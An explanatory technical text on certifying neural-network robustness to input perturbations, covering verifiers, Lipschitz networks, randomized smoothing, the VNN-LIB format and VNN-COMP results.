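When an incomplete verifier returns "unknown", its lower bound was not positive, but the true minimum may still be positive, as it is at radius 0.96 on the small network. Maleki and Adibi call robust inputs that a verifier fails to certify false negatives, and note that another method may succeed on them. A proof from any sound verifier is enough to establish robustness, even if other verifiers fail.

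They tested this on an MNIST network with two verifiers, one based on linear programming and one on semidefinite programming. Alone, the linear verifier certified 14% of the inputs and the semidefinite one 22%. Running the faster linear verifier first and the semidefinite one only on the remaining inputs certified 36% and took 72 minutes, compared with 156 for the semidefinite verifier alone. The semidefinite bound is tighter in theory and should have certified every input that the linear one did, but its solver often failed to converge. An "unknown" result can therefore come from numerical trouble as well as from a loose bound.

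If a complete verifier runs out of time, some subproblems remain open. The closed ones contain no counterexample, but any open one might, so closing 99% of the subproblems neither certifies that the input is robust nor shows that it is 99% likely to be.

Whoever runs the experiment chooses the time limit. In the 2025 competition, those who proposed a set of problems also set its time limits, which could total at most six hours. A set of 100 images could therefore allow 3.6 minutes per image.

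Some problems remain unsolved even with longer time limits. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, gave each verifier an hour per image on a large collection of published networks, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.012. For the ReLU networks without pooling layers, 192 of 2,500 MNIST problems and 136 of 2,500 CIFAR-10 problems remained unsolved by any of three verifiers running on graphics processors. BaDNB solved more of the CIFAR-10 problems than α,β-CROWN (2,332 versus 1,828) but far fewer of the MNIST problems (1,188 versus 2,247).

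In such comparisons, a problem counts as "solved" if the verifier finds either a proof of robustness or a counterexample. By König's count, 2,180 of the 2,308 solved MNIST problems ended in a proof, but only 102 of the 2,364 solved CIFAR-10 problems did. The verifiers were about equally successful on the two datasets, but almost all of their CIFAR-10 results showed that the networks were not robust.

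## Certificates from Lipschitz constants and from random noise

Bound propagation and branch-and-bound analyze a network that is already trained, and on many networks they run out of time or return "unknown". A designer can avoid the search by choosing a classifier whose certified radius follows from a simple formula. Lipschitz networks limit how fast the scores can change with the input. Randomized smoothing classifies many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the most frequent answer.

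### From a Lipschitz constant to a radius

A function is L-Lipschitz in a given norm if changing the input by some amount never changes the output by more than L times that amount. If the margin m has this property, then for every perturbation δ

m(x + δ) ≥ m(x) − L‖δ‖.

The right-hand side is positive as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than m(x)/L, so the class stays the same within that radius. Computing the certificate takes one run of the network and one division. The same L holds at every input, so there is no need to compute new bounds for each image.

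Designers usually know L for the whole vector of scores rather than for the margin, which adds a factor to the formula. In ℓ2, a perturbation δ moves the score vector by a length of at most L‖δ‖₂. The lead of class A over a rival B shrinks fastest when A's score falls and B's rises by the same amount. If the score vector moves by a length of 1, each of the two scores can move by 1/√2, so the lead shrinks by 2/√2 = √2. The certified radius is therefore

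m(x) / (√2·L).

For a general ℓp norm, Brau and colleagues give the factor as 2^(1/q), where ℓq is the dual norm. The factor is 2 for ℓ∞ and 1 for ℓ1.

The formula needs a value for L. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a general network is NP-hard. Designers therefore bound L from above by multiplying the layers' constants. If one layer can at most double a change and the next can at most triple it, together they can enlarge it at most sixfold. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves the rule for any composition of functions. ReLU contributes a factor of 1, because it never moves two values further apart. A linear layer's constant in ℓ2 is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can lengthen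 a vector.

The first layer of the small network computes 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − 2x₂. Its weight rows, (2, 1) and (1, −2), are perpendicular and both have length √5, so the layer multiplies the length of every vector by √5. The output weights, 2 and −1, also have length √5. The product, 5, is a Lipschitz constant for the margin itself, so the √2 does not appear. The margin at (2, 0) is 7, which gives a radius of 7/5 = 1.4. This is the true ℓ2 radius, and linear bounds and intervals both gave smaller values.

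In ℓ∞, the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. That sum is 3 for both layers, so the product is 9 and the certified radius is 7/9 ≈ 0.778, while the true radius is 1. Interval propagation gave the same certified radius because it also allows both neurons to take their worst values at once.

### Orthogonal layers

The ℓ2 product is exact on the small network because its first weight matrix is √5 times an orthogonal matrix. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW is the identity matrix. The squared length of W(x − y) is then (x − y)ᵀWᵀW(x − y), which equals the squared length of x − y. An orthogonal layer therefore preserves all distances and has Lipschitz constant 1.

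Ordinary training produces matrices that stretch some directions and shrink others, and the product of their norms can be far larger than the true Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer triples the first coordinate and divides the second by three, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but each has a norm of 3, so the product is 9. With ten such pairs, the true constant is still 1, but the product is about 3.5 billion, and the certified radius shrinks accordingly. With orthogonal layers, the product is 1 at any depth, which is the true constant of the combined linear layers.

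The functions between the layers also matter. ReLU maps all negative numbers to zero, which can destroy differences between inputs that the margin depends on. Designers of Lipschitz networks often use MaxMin instead, which sorts values in pairs and so preserves the length of the vector. The network in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels (the separate sets of values that a layer computes across the image) and leaves the rest unchanged.

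A training step normally destroys orthogonality, and Brau and colleagues distinguish designs by how they deal with this. Some add a penalty for departing from orthogonality, which brings the matrices close to it without guaranteeing it. Others train unrestricted numbers and compute an orthogonal matrix from them. Lai and colleagues use the formula

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

which gives an orthogonal matrix for any V with independent columns. If V has a single column, W is a reflection. The first matrix of the small network, divided by √5, is the reflection with V = (1, −4.24).

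Some older constructions approximate the orthogonal matrix step by step, and stopping too early can leave a Lipschitz constant above 1, which makes the certified radius too large. Lai and colleagues point to this risk in SOC, which cuts off an infinite series after a few terms. They also report that the iteration in LOT, another construction, failed from some starting values even in 64-bit arithmetic. Their own formula needs no iteration.

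LipNeXt's optimiser moves from one orthogonal matrix to another. Doing this exactly requires computing a matrix exponential, which takes a lot of computation. Since the training steps are small, Hu and colleagues replace the exponential with the first few terms of its series. The errors would add up, so after every pass through the training data they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

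A network for images also has to combine information from neighbouring pixels, usually by convolution, which replaces each value with a weighted sum of the values around it. Hu and colleagues prove that, for images that wrap around at their edges, a convolution within a single channel preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the image and may reverse the sign of its values. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel, in four directions, and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. Without the shifts, its accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

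Attention, the central operation of the transformer networks behind current language models, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Researchers have built substitutes that do have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those certified for convolutional networks.

### Margins and certified accuracy in ℓ2

A known constant is useful only if the margins are large enough. In a network with L = 1, an image needs a margin above 0.2 to be certified at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.141), and a margin above 1.41 to be certified at radius 1. Multiplying all scores by ten does not help, because it also multiplies L by ten.

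A large margin is weak evidence of robustness unless the Lipschitz constant is also small. Brau and colleagues plot the margins of two networks around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin of ResNet-56, an ordinary network, is 10.2 at the image but falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. The other, a Lipschitz network, is certified on the same image up to a distance of about 0.24.

Training therefore has to produce large margins under a fixed Lipschitz constant. Lai and colleagues show that a small constant restricts how flexibly a network can fit its training data, so it can't give every image a large margin. Their training method stops rewarding the network for images whose margins are already large enough, which leaves more capacity for the others. On CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes, their method gave a median certified radius of 0.284, compared with 0.258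 under the usual training objective.

The next table gives recent ℓ2 results for LipNeXt and for BRONet, the network of Lai and colleagues. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version. The figures are percentages of test images, and the last four columns give certified accuracy.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy without perturbation | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
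|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 | – |
| CIFAR-100, LipNeXt | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet, LipNeXt | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 | – |
| ImageNet, BRONet | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 | – |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt trained for 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt trained for 1 | 41.0 | – | – | – | 22.4 |

These radii are in ℓ2. At radius 36/255, a single colour value can change by 36 of its 255 steps only if every other value stays the same. At radius 1, one value can go from its minimum to its maximum.

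The two LipNeXt rows for ImageNet describe different networks. Training for the larger radius lowered ordinary accuracy by 16 points, so neither network has both 57.0% ordinary accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1. The same trade-off appears on CIFAR-10. AOL, an older network trained without extra data, certifies 49.0% of images at radius 108/255. This is more than any LipNeXt trained on the same data, but AOL classifies only 71.6% of unaltered images correctly.

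Size and data explain part of the progress. The ImageNet versions of LipNeXt in the table have two billion parameters (the values learned in training), and BRONet has 86 million. BRONet's ImageNet figures rely on two million extra training images from a generative model. Without them it certifies 37.6% at 36/255, so LipNeXt leads by 3.6 points on equal data and by half a point over BRONet's best result. The CIFAR rows for LipNeXt also rely on generated images. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy, so further gains at that rate would soon require enormous datasets.

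### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing takes a base classifier f, which can have any architecture, and defines a smoothed classifier g from it. The output g(x) is the class that f is most likely to return when independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate of x. This class is A, with probability p_A, and the runner-up is B, with probability p_B.

The idea was already in use when Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact ℓ2 radius that follows from these two probabilities:

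R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose an attacker moves the input by δ, a vector of length r. The cloud of noisy inputs moves with it, so points far along the direction of δ become more likely and points on the opposite side become less likely. The change in a point's likelihood depends only on its position along δ, because Gaussian noise looks the same in all directions.

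The probability of A therefore falls the most if f returns A on everything behind a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and another class beyond it. For the unmoved cloud to have probability p_A behind that boundary, the boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. After the move it is only σΦ⁻¹(p_A) − r away, so the probability of A is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).

By the same reasoning, the probability of B can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). A remains more probable than B as long as the lower bound on A's probability exceeds this upper bound, which holds for every r below R. Some base classifiers have flat boundaries of this kind, so p_A and p_B alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

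With σ = 0.5, p_A at least 0.99 and p_B at most 0.01, the certified radius is 0.25·(2.326 + 2.326) = 1.16 in ℓ2.

Certificates from random noise can also be derived from Lipschitz constants. Brau and colleagues point out that if the score of a class is Φ⁻¹ of its probability under the noise, each score is Lipschitz in ℓ2 with constant 1/σ, whatever the base classifier. The noise therefore bounds the Lipschitz constant, as orthogonal layers do in a Lipschitz network. The difference between two scores has a constant of at most 2/σ, and dividing the difference by 2/σ gives the certified radius R.

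### Which classifier the certificate covers

The certificate holds for the smoothed classifier g, but the network f may change its answer well inside the certified radius. At (2, 0) with σ = 2, the small network predicts A for about 80.5% of noisy inputs and B for the rest, so R = 2Φ⁻¹(0.805), or about 1.72. However, the network is robust only up to a radius of 1.4. At (1.1, −1.2), which is 1.5 away from the input, its margin is −0.5 and it predicts B, while the smoothed classifier still predicts A.

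The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, which classifies each input by a vote over noisy copies of it. It does not apply if an operator runs the base network alone, perhaps to save computation.

Even then, the vote only approximates g. Nobody can compute the exact probabilities for a large network, so the operator runs f on a finite number of noisy copies of the input and counts how often it predicts each class. The wrong class may lead by chance, so a system that answers without checking that the lead is statistically significant can differ from g.

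### Sampling, abstention and the error probability

The radius formula needs reliable values for p_A and p_B. Cullen and colleagues describe the usual solution, which is to replace p_A with a lower confidence bound and p_B with an upper one. Many implementations bound only p_A, since p_B can't exceed 1 − p_A. The radius then simplifies to σ times Φ⁻¹ of the lower bound on p_A.

A typical procedure first guesses the most likely class from a small number of noisy copies. It then draws a large number n of new copies, so that the same sample is not used both to choose the class and to estimate its probability, and counts how often f returns the guessed class. From this count it computes a lower bound on p_A that holds with probability at least 1 − α. If the bound is above one half, the procedure returns the class and the radius. Otherwise it abstains.

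With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, about 99,100 votes for A are enough to establish that p_A is at least 0.99, which gives the radius of 1.16 at σ = 0.5. If A receives 50,300 votes, a majority of the sample, the lower bound is still slightly below one half, so the procedure abstains. Published certified accuracy normally counts abstentions as failures. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), for example, counts an image only if the procedure returns the correct class, does not abstain and certifies more than the stated radius.

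The number of samples limits the radius even when every vote goes to A. A class with probability p wins all n votes with probability pⁿ, so the highest possible lower bound on p is α^(1/n). For 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, this bound is 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

| Samples | Largest radius at α = 0.001 | With σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
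| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

Taking ten times as many samples increases the certified radius only slightly, so certifying a larger radius usually requires a larger σ. The added noise makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers p_A. At σ = 0.5, the standard deviation of the noise is half the range of a colour value. If σ is too small, the certified radius falls short of the radius within which the network is actually robust. For the small network at σ = 0.25, 100,000 samples can certify a radius of at most 0.95, although even the base network is robust up to 1.4.

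The error probability α applies to each input separately. Over 10,000 inputs at α = 0.001, up to 10 bounds would be wrong on average. If every bound had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would exceed 99.99%. A wrong bound does not always make the certificate false, because the formula assumes the least favourable base classifier, but nobody can tell which certificates are affected.

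Setting α to one in ten million for each input is enough for all 10,000 bounds to hold together with a probability of 99.9%. Hu and colleagues object that a lower error rate takes many more samples, and that even 0.1% is too high where a guarantee must be absolute. They are right about absolute guarantees, since no number of samples brings α down to zero. But when all votes agree, lowering α from 0.1% to one in ten million requires only 7/3 as many samples for the same radius. With 100,000 samples, the change lowers the maximum radius from 3.81σ to 3.60σ.

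The basic computation that sampling requires is a more serious obstacle. Certifying 10,000 images with 100,000 samples each takes a billion runs of the network, whereas a Lipschitz network needs 10,000. Hu and colleagues report that this is why most evaluations of smoothing use at most 1,000 test images. Cullen and colleagues note that many processors can share the work because the samples are independent. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

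### How the noise determines the norm

Gaussian noise gives an ℓ2 certificate because its density depends only on the Euclidean distance from the centre. Other noise gives certificates in other norms. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes a general form of the method that allows any noise and uses a measure of how far a change of input moves the noise distribution. The certificate gives how far the distribution can move before the majority answer may change.

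Laplace noise gives an ℓ1 certificate. With scale λ, its density at a displacement z from the centre is proportional to exp(−‖z‖₁/λ). Moving the centre by δ changes the density at any point by a factor of at most exp(‖δ‖₁/λ), so the combined probability of all classes other than A can grow by at most that factor. A keeps its majority as long as this combined probability stays below one half, which gives

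R = λ·ln(1 / (2(1 − p_A))).

For p_A = 0.99, the ℓ1 radius is 3.91λ.

Uniform noise also gives an ℓ1 certificate. If the noise in each coordinate is equally likely to take any value between −λ and λ, the noisy inputs fill a cube around x. When x moves by δ, the old and new cubes share at least a fraction 1 − ‖δ‖₁/(2λ) of their volume. The probability of any class therefore changes by at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ), and A remains the most likely class up to an ℓ1 radius of λ(p_A − p_B). This radius cannot exceed λ, even when p_A = 1, whereas the Laplace radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1.

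Smoothing works less well in ℓ∞, where the radii it can certify shrink as the number of input coordinates grows.

### Denoisers in front of large classifiers

On large images, smoothing reached useful certified accuracy much earlier than Lipschitz networks. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. LipNeXt, a two-billion-parameter Lipschitz network from 2026, certifies 41.2% at a radius of 0.141 and, after separate training, 22.4% at a radius of 1. The comparison is rough because the radii differ and the 2019 certificates are probabilistic.

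The size of a smoothing certificate depends on how well the base classifier recognises noisy images, and classifiers trained only on clean photographs do this poorly. Cohen and colleagues' method turns any classifier that is accurate under Gaussian noise into a certifiably robust one. To get such a classifier, one can train it on noisy images or use a separate network, called a denoiser, to remove the noise before classifying.

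Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many small steps, so they contain a powerful denoiser. In 2022, Carlini and co-workers used one for smoothing. Their method adds Gaussian noise to the image, denoises it with the diffusion model, classifies the result, and repeats this for every vote. The denoiser and the classifier together act as the base classifier, so the radius formula applies unchanged. A poor denoiser lowers p_A and therefore the radius, but it cannot make the certificate unsound.

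This allows designers to use large pretrained networks. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) combines a diffusion model for 256 × 256 images with BEiT-large, a classifier with 88.6% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. The ImageNet experiments in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* pair a denoiser of 552 million parameters with a classifier of 87 million. Each vote requires running both networks, so most of the computation goes into removing the added noise.

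A denoised image differs from a real photograph, and a classifier trained on photographs may misclassify it. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* identifies this mismatch as a weakness of the method and reports significantly better ℓ2 certificates after making the classifier robust to it.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* found that extra denoising steps, which add randomness of their own, lowered accuracy on unaltered images. Taking a majority vote over five denoised versions of each noisy image, instead of using one, lowered that accuracy further but raised certified accuracy. The paper attributes this to voting concentrating the answers on the leading class. On easy images, where the leading class is usually correct, this raises p_A.

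## Which norms, radii and units current tools accept

To get a certificate, a user has to describe the perturbation set in a form the tool accepts. Most verifiers accept a box, which gives every input coordinate its own lower and upper limit. An ℓ∞ ball of radius ε is a box whose sides all have length 2ε. Randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks usually certify ℓ2 balls instead. A tool may accept a norm but give loose bounds for it, and it may measure the radius in different units than the user expects.

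### Writing a perturbation set in VNN-LIB

Most verifiers read the network from a file in the ONNX exchange format and the property from a separate file in the VNN-LIB language. Roy, Antony and colleagues explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) that this separation lets a verifier work on the same network file that the operator runs.

A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample. For the small network at (2, 0) and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.9, with Y[0] and Y[1] as the scores of A and B, a query in version 2.0 looks like this, apart from a line that gives the version:

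```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))
(assert (>= X[0] 1.1))
(assert (<= X[0] 2.9))
(assert (>= X[1] -0.9))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.9))
(assert (>= Y[1] Y[0]))
```

The four conditions on X describe the box, and the last one requires B to score at least as high as A. If the verifier returns "unsat", no input meets all the conditions, so the network is robust within the box. If it returns "sat", it has found a counterexample. With ten classes, the last condition becomes nine alternatives joined by "or", because any of the nine wrong classes could match or outscore the correct one.

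The ℓ∞ ball suits this language because it needs only a lower and an upper bound on each coordinate. The table shows what each ball requires for a 32 × 32 colour image.

| Ball | How to write it | Size for one CIFAR-10 image |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | two limits per coordinate | 6,144 inequalities |
| ℓ0, counting pixels | one box per choice of pixels, joined by "or" | 1,024 boxes for one pixel, 523,776 for two |
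| ℓ1 | one linear inequality per pattern of signs | about 10⁹²⁵ inequalities |
| ℓ2 | one inequality with squares | 1 inequality |

VNN-LIB has no absolute value, so describing an ℓ1 ball takes many linear constraints, one for each way of assigning plus and minus signs to the input changes. The sum of absolute changes is at most ε only if each of these signed sums is at most ε.

For the ℓ2 ball, the grammar of version 2.0 allows variables to multiply each other. A ball of radius 1.3 around (2, 0) takes a single line:

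```
(assert (<= (+ (* (- X[0] 2.0) (- X[0] 2.0)) (* X[1] X[1])) 1.69))
```

Roy and colleagues state that version 1.0 already had the same arithmetic operations, whereas Ladner and colleagues list nonlinear operations among the advances of 2.0. In either version, a verifier may reject a query that the grammar permits. Version 2.0 came with a set of "logics", which are named parts of the language that a verifier may support, and a standard command for listing a verifier's capabilities (Daggitt, 2025, *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*). The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* collects these lists by installing each registered solver and running the command. Users can search the database for solvers that support, for example, both the arithmetic class POLY and convolutional layers.

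The yearly verification competition, VNN-COMP, offers only indirect evidence of which solvers accept an ℓ2 ball. None of the tool descriptions in its last two reports mentions an ℓ2 ball as an input set. In 2026, the problem set adaptive_cruise_control_non_linear_2026 existed only in the VNN-LIB 2.0 format. Ladner and colleagues report totals that imply α,β-CROWN had the top score on it and a new tool, vibecheck, earned at least 74 of the 100 points. They do not describe the problems, however, and the nonlinear conditions may apply to the outputs rather than the inputs.

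A user can also build the ball into the network by adding an output that computes the distance from the centre. The query then requires this output to be at most ε, inside a box that surrounds the ball. ReLUs are enough to compute the ℓ1 distance, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The ℓ2 distance needs a squaring operation, which fewer verifiers support. Some competition problems already use a similar method. In ml4acopf, a problem set about electrical power grids, the network contains the quadratic and trigonometric functions that the property needs, because the older format has no trigonometric functions.

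This workaround can greatly reduce precision, because a verifier that computes its first bounds over the surrounding box includes corners √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ℓ2 ball (55 times for a CIFAR-10 image).

Version 2.0 can also describe sets of input pairs. A query can express global robustness this way, by declaring two copies of the same network and limiting the difference between their inputs. Two of the new problem sets in 2026, both based on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, exist only in this version because they involve several networks or several copies of the same network.

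### The tools compared

The next table covers six competition tools and three alternatives. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, did not compete in 2025 or 2026. Cohen and colleagues' method represents randomized smoothing, and LipNeXt represents Lipschitz networks. For the competition tools, the entries on networks are based on the problems the teams entered and on the teams' own descriptions, which appear in Kaulen and colleagues' and Ladner and colleagues' reports.

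| Tool | Perturbation sets | Guarantee | Complete? | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN with auto_LiRPA | boxes; the CROWN bounds also cover ℓp balls for p ≥ 1 | proof | for ReLU networks | convolutional, residual, recurrent, transformer; many non-linear functions |
| NeuralSAT | boxes | proof | for ReLU networks | all those in the regular track |
| PyRAT | boxes; relations between several inputs | proof, allowing for rounding on ordinary processors | for ReLU networks | fully connected, convolutional, recurrent, transformer |
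| CORA | boxes | proof | no claim | fully connected, convolutional, residual |
| NNV | boxes | proof, or a probability in conformal mode | in exact mode | convolutional, recurrent, graph, image segmentation |
| nnenum | boxes | proof | for ReLU networks | ReLU networks with convolutions, some residual ones |
| Marabou | boxes and other linear constraints | proof | for piecewise-linear networks | piecewise-linear and some other non-linear functions |
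| Smoothing with Gaussian noise | ℓ2 balls | proof with a stated error probability | no | any base classifier |
| LipNeXt | ℓ2 balls | proof | no | its own architecture only |

auto_LiRPA is the library that computes the linear bounds in α,β-CROWN. It handles tanh, sigmoid and trigonometric functions as well as ReLU, but the completeness argument given earlier covers only ReLU networks. Marabou has widened its range in a similar way. The original version supported only ReLU and maximum functions, and *Marabou 2.0* describes more than ten types of non-linear constraint.

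Boxes include more than ℓ∞ balls. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that predict how long a mechanical component will last, and their robustness problems perturb 2 to 16 inputs by 5% to 40% and keep the others fixed. For VGG-16, a large image classifier, some problems let only one randomly chosen pixel change, so a proof covers only that pixel. Proving ℓ0 robustness to any one-pixel change would require a separate box for each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image.

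### A norm that a tool accepts but bounds loosely

CROWN's formula gives a valid bound for every ℓp ball with p ≥ 1, but the bound can be tight in one norm and very loose in another. Consider a network with n inputs, all zero at the image to certify, and the margin

m(x) = c − ReLU(x₁) − … − ReLU(xₙ).

In both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ2 ball of radius ε, each input ranges from −ε to ε, so every ReLU is unstable and has the upper line xᵢ/2 + ε/2.

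In ℓ∞, the worst change raises every input to ε and lowers the margin by nε. The upper lines also allow a loss of nε/2 + nε/2 = nε, so the linear bound is exact.

In ℓ2, the worst change of length ε is spread evenly across all n inputs, so each rises by ε/√n and the margin falls by √n·ε. The upper lines allow the margin to fall by √n·ε/2 + nε/2. With 3,072 inputs, the true fall is 55ε and the bound is 1,564ε, so the certified ℓ2 radius is 1/28 of the true one.

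The bound is loose because the relaxation treats the neurons separately, although they cannot all reach ε at once within the ball. On the small network, with only two ReLUs, the ℓ2 bound was just slightly loose. A Lipschitz bound is exact in this example because the margin changes by at most √n per unit of ℓ2 distance, which gives the true radius c/√n without any search.

### What VNN-COMP measures

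VNN-COMP is the main public test of these verifiers. The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost, and each team chooses a machine with either many CPU cores or a GPU. In 2026, ten of the thirteen tools used a GPU.

A problem set enters the regular track if at least half of the teams vote for it, and the extended track if fewer do. The best tool on each set gets 100 points and the others get proportionally fewer, so a tool can score 100 without solving every problem. Tools that finish within the time limit get no bonus for speed.

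In 2025, seven tools finished, and there were 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. In 2026, the regular track had 24 sets with 3,373 problems, and the extended track had 6 sets with 245 problems. The table gives regular-track results for the top six tools of 2026 and three others. Its 2025 scores are the ones for which the organisers allowed no numerical tolerance when checking counterexamples.

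| Tool | Score 2025 (of 1,600) | Score 2026 (of 2,400) | Proofs 2026 | Counterexamples 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| vibecheck | – | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 |
| SuperSimple | – | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |
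| nnenum | 740.3 | 489.3 | 683 | 695 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 450.8 | 204 | 355 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the regular problems in 2026. That figure depends heavily on which problems people proposed and how long they allowed for each. SuperSimple, which Kaulen entered as a baseline, only runs an attack and then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, without any branching or graphics processor. It still solved 46% of the problems, mostly by finding counterexamples.

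Vibecheck came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had the AI programming tool Claude Code write it over two months. It combines known techniques such as zonotopes, star sets, MILP and branch and bound. Its score suggests that building a competitive verifier now takes much less effort than it used to, although a competition score cannot prove that the code is sound.

### How large the networks and radii are

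Parameter count is a weak predictor of how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, and its 18 problems share six hours of computing time. Another set of problems includes image generators with up to 68 million parameters, but only five of their inputs can vary. The image classifiers for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet have between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters. LipNeXt can have up to two billion because its certificate needs no search.

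Transformers in the competition are much smaller. The α,β-CROWN team proposed two vision transformers for CIFAR-10 with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, two or three layers and three attention heads. To make them easier to verify, the team also replaced the usual layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear operation at run time. The networks correctly classify 59.8% and 62.2% of unaltered images.

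The ℓ∞ radius for these transformers is 1/255, one step in each colour value. The team removed images for which a strong attack found a counterexample and images that simple linear bounds could certify. It then kept 100 images per network, with 100 seconds for each. The share of these problems that a tool solves is therefore not the network's certified accuracy.

A new problem set in 2026 uses six convolutional networks produced by certified training, at ℓ∞ radii of 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on Tiny-ImageNet. Before choosing the problems, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images per network for up to 1,000 seconds each. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, including 14.3% of those for a wide network at 2/255 and 1.3% of those for the network of the same design at 8/255. A larger radius does not always make a problem harder, and the difference between these two networks is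 partly due to their different training.

### Answers that are not proofs of robustness

Some tools report that a property holds without proving it for every input in the set. SobolBox evaluates the network at points spread evenly through the input box, then uses optimisation to search for more extreme outputs. If the range of outputs it finds contains no violation, it returns "unsat". The true range may be wider, and SobolBox's developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound".

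The competition accepts an "unsat" answer unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so the proofs it counts are unrefuted answers rather than certificates. In 2025 the organisers credited SobolBox with 1,122 proofs, more than PyRAT's 1,074. SobolBox's total fell to 740 when they accepted other tools' counterexamples within a small numerical tolerance.

For large networks, NNV has a mode based on conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a sample to predict where new outputs will fall. In the simplest version, the user draws 99 random inputs from the perturbation set and records the lowest margin. The chance that another input drawn from the same distribution has a lower margin is at most 1 in 100. n2v, the Python successor to NNV, offers a similar mode.

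This guarantees nothing about the worst input. At an ℓ∞ radius of 1.2, 99 random inputs have roughly a one in four chance of all missing the corner where the small network predicts B. The user would then have a valid 99% statement about random perturbations, even though the network is not robust.

In randomized smoothing, by contrast, the error probability applies only to the sampled bound on the class probabilities. If that bound is correct, the certificate holds even for the worst perturbation.

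The CLEVER score, which IBM researchers and co-workers published in 2018, estimates a robust radius but does not prove it. The method samples the gradient of the margin at random points near the input, then fits a statistical distribution to the largest gradient norms to estimate the local Lipschitz constant. The score is the margin divided by this estimate, so if the estimate is too low, the score is larger than the radius the true constant would give.

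On the small network at (2, 0), the steepest gradient has length 5 and covers most of the neighbourhood, so the score would be close to the true ℓ2 radius of 1.4. On a network with thousands of inputs, sampling can miss a steep region. Suppose a neuron becomes active only when one coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image rises by more than a tenth of the sampling radius. Fewer than one in fifty million random points in the ℓ2 ball would activate it, but an attacker could activate it by changing that coordinate alone.

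### Pixel values and standardised inputs

A sound proof can cover a much smaller set than the user intended if the radius is in the wrong units. For many image classifiers, a preprocessing step standardises each colour channel by subtracting the mean of the training images and dividing by their standard deviation. The limits in a VNN-LIB file apply to the numbers that enter the network file. If standardisation happens before that point, the limits are in standard deviations, not pixel values.

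With a standard deviation of 0.247, a standardised change of 8/255 corresponds to a pixel change of 0.247 × 8/255, or about 2/255. A user who intends a pixel radius of 8/255 but enters it as a standardised radius gets a valid certificate for only about a quarter of the intended radius. The network then looks more robust than it is, because the tool can certify more images at the smaller radius.

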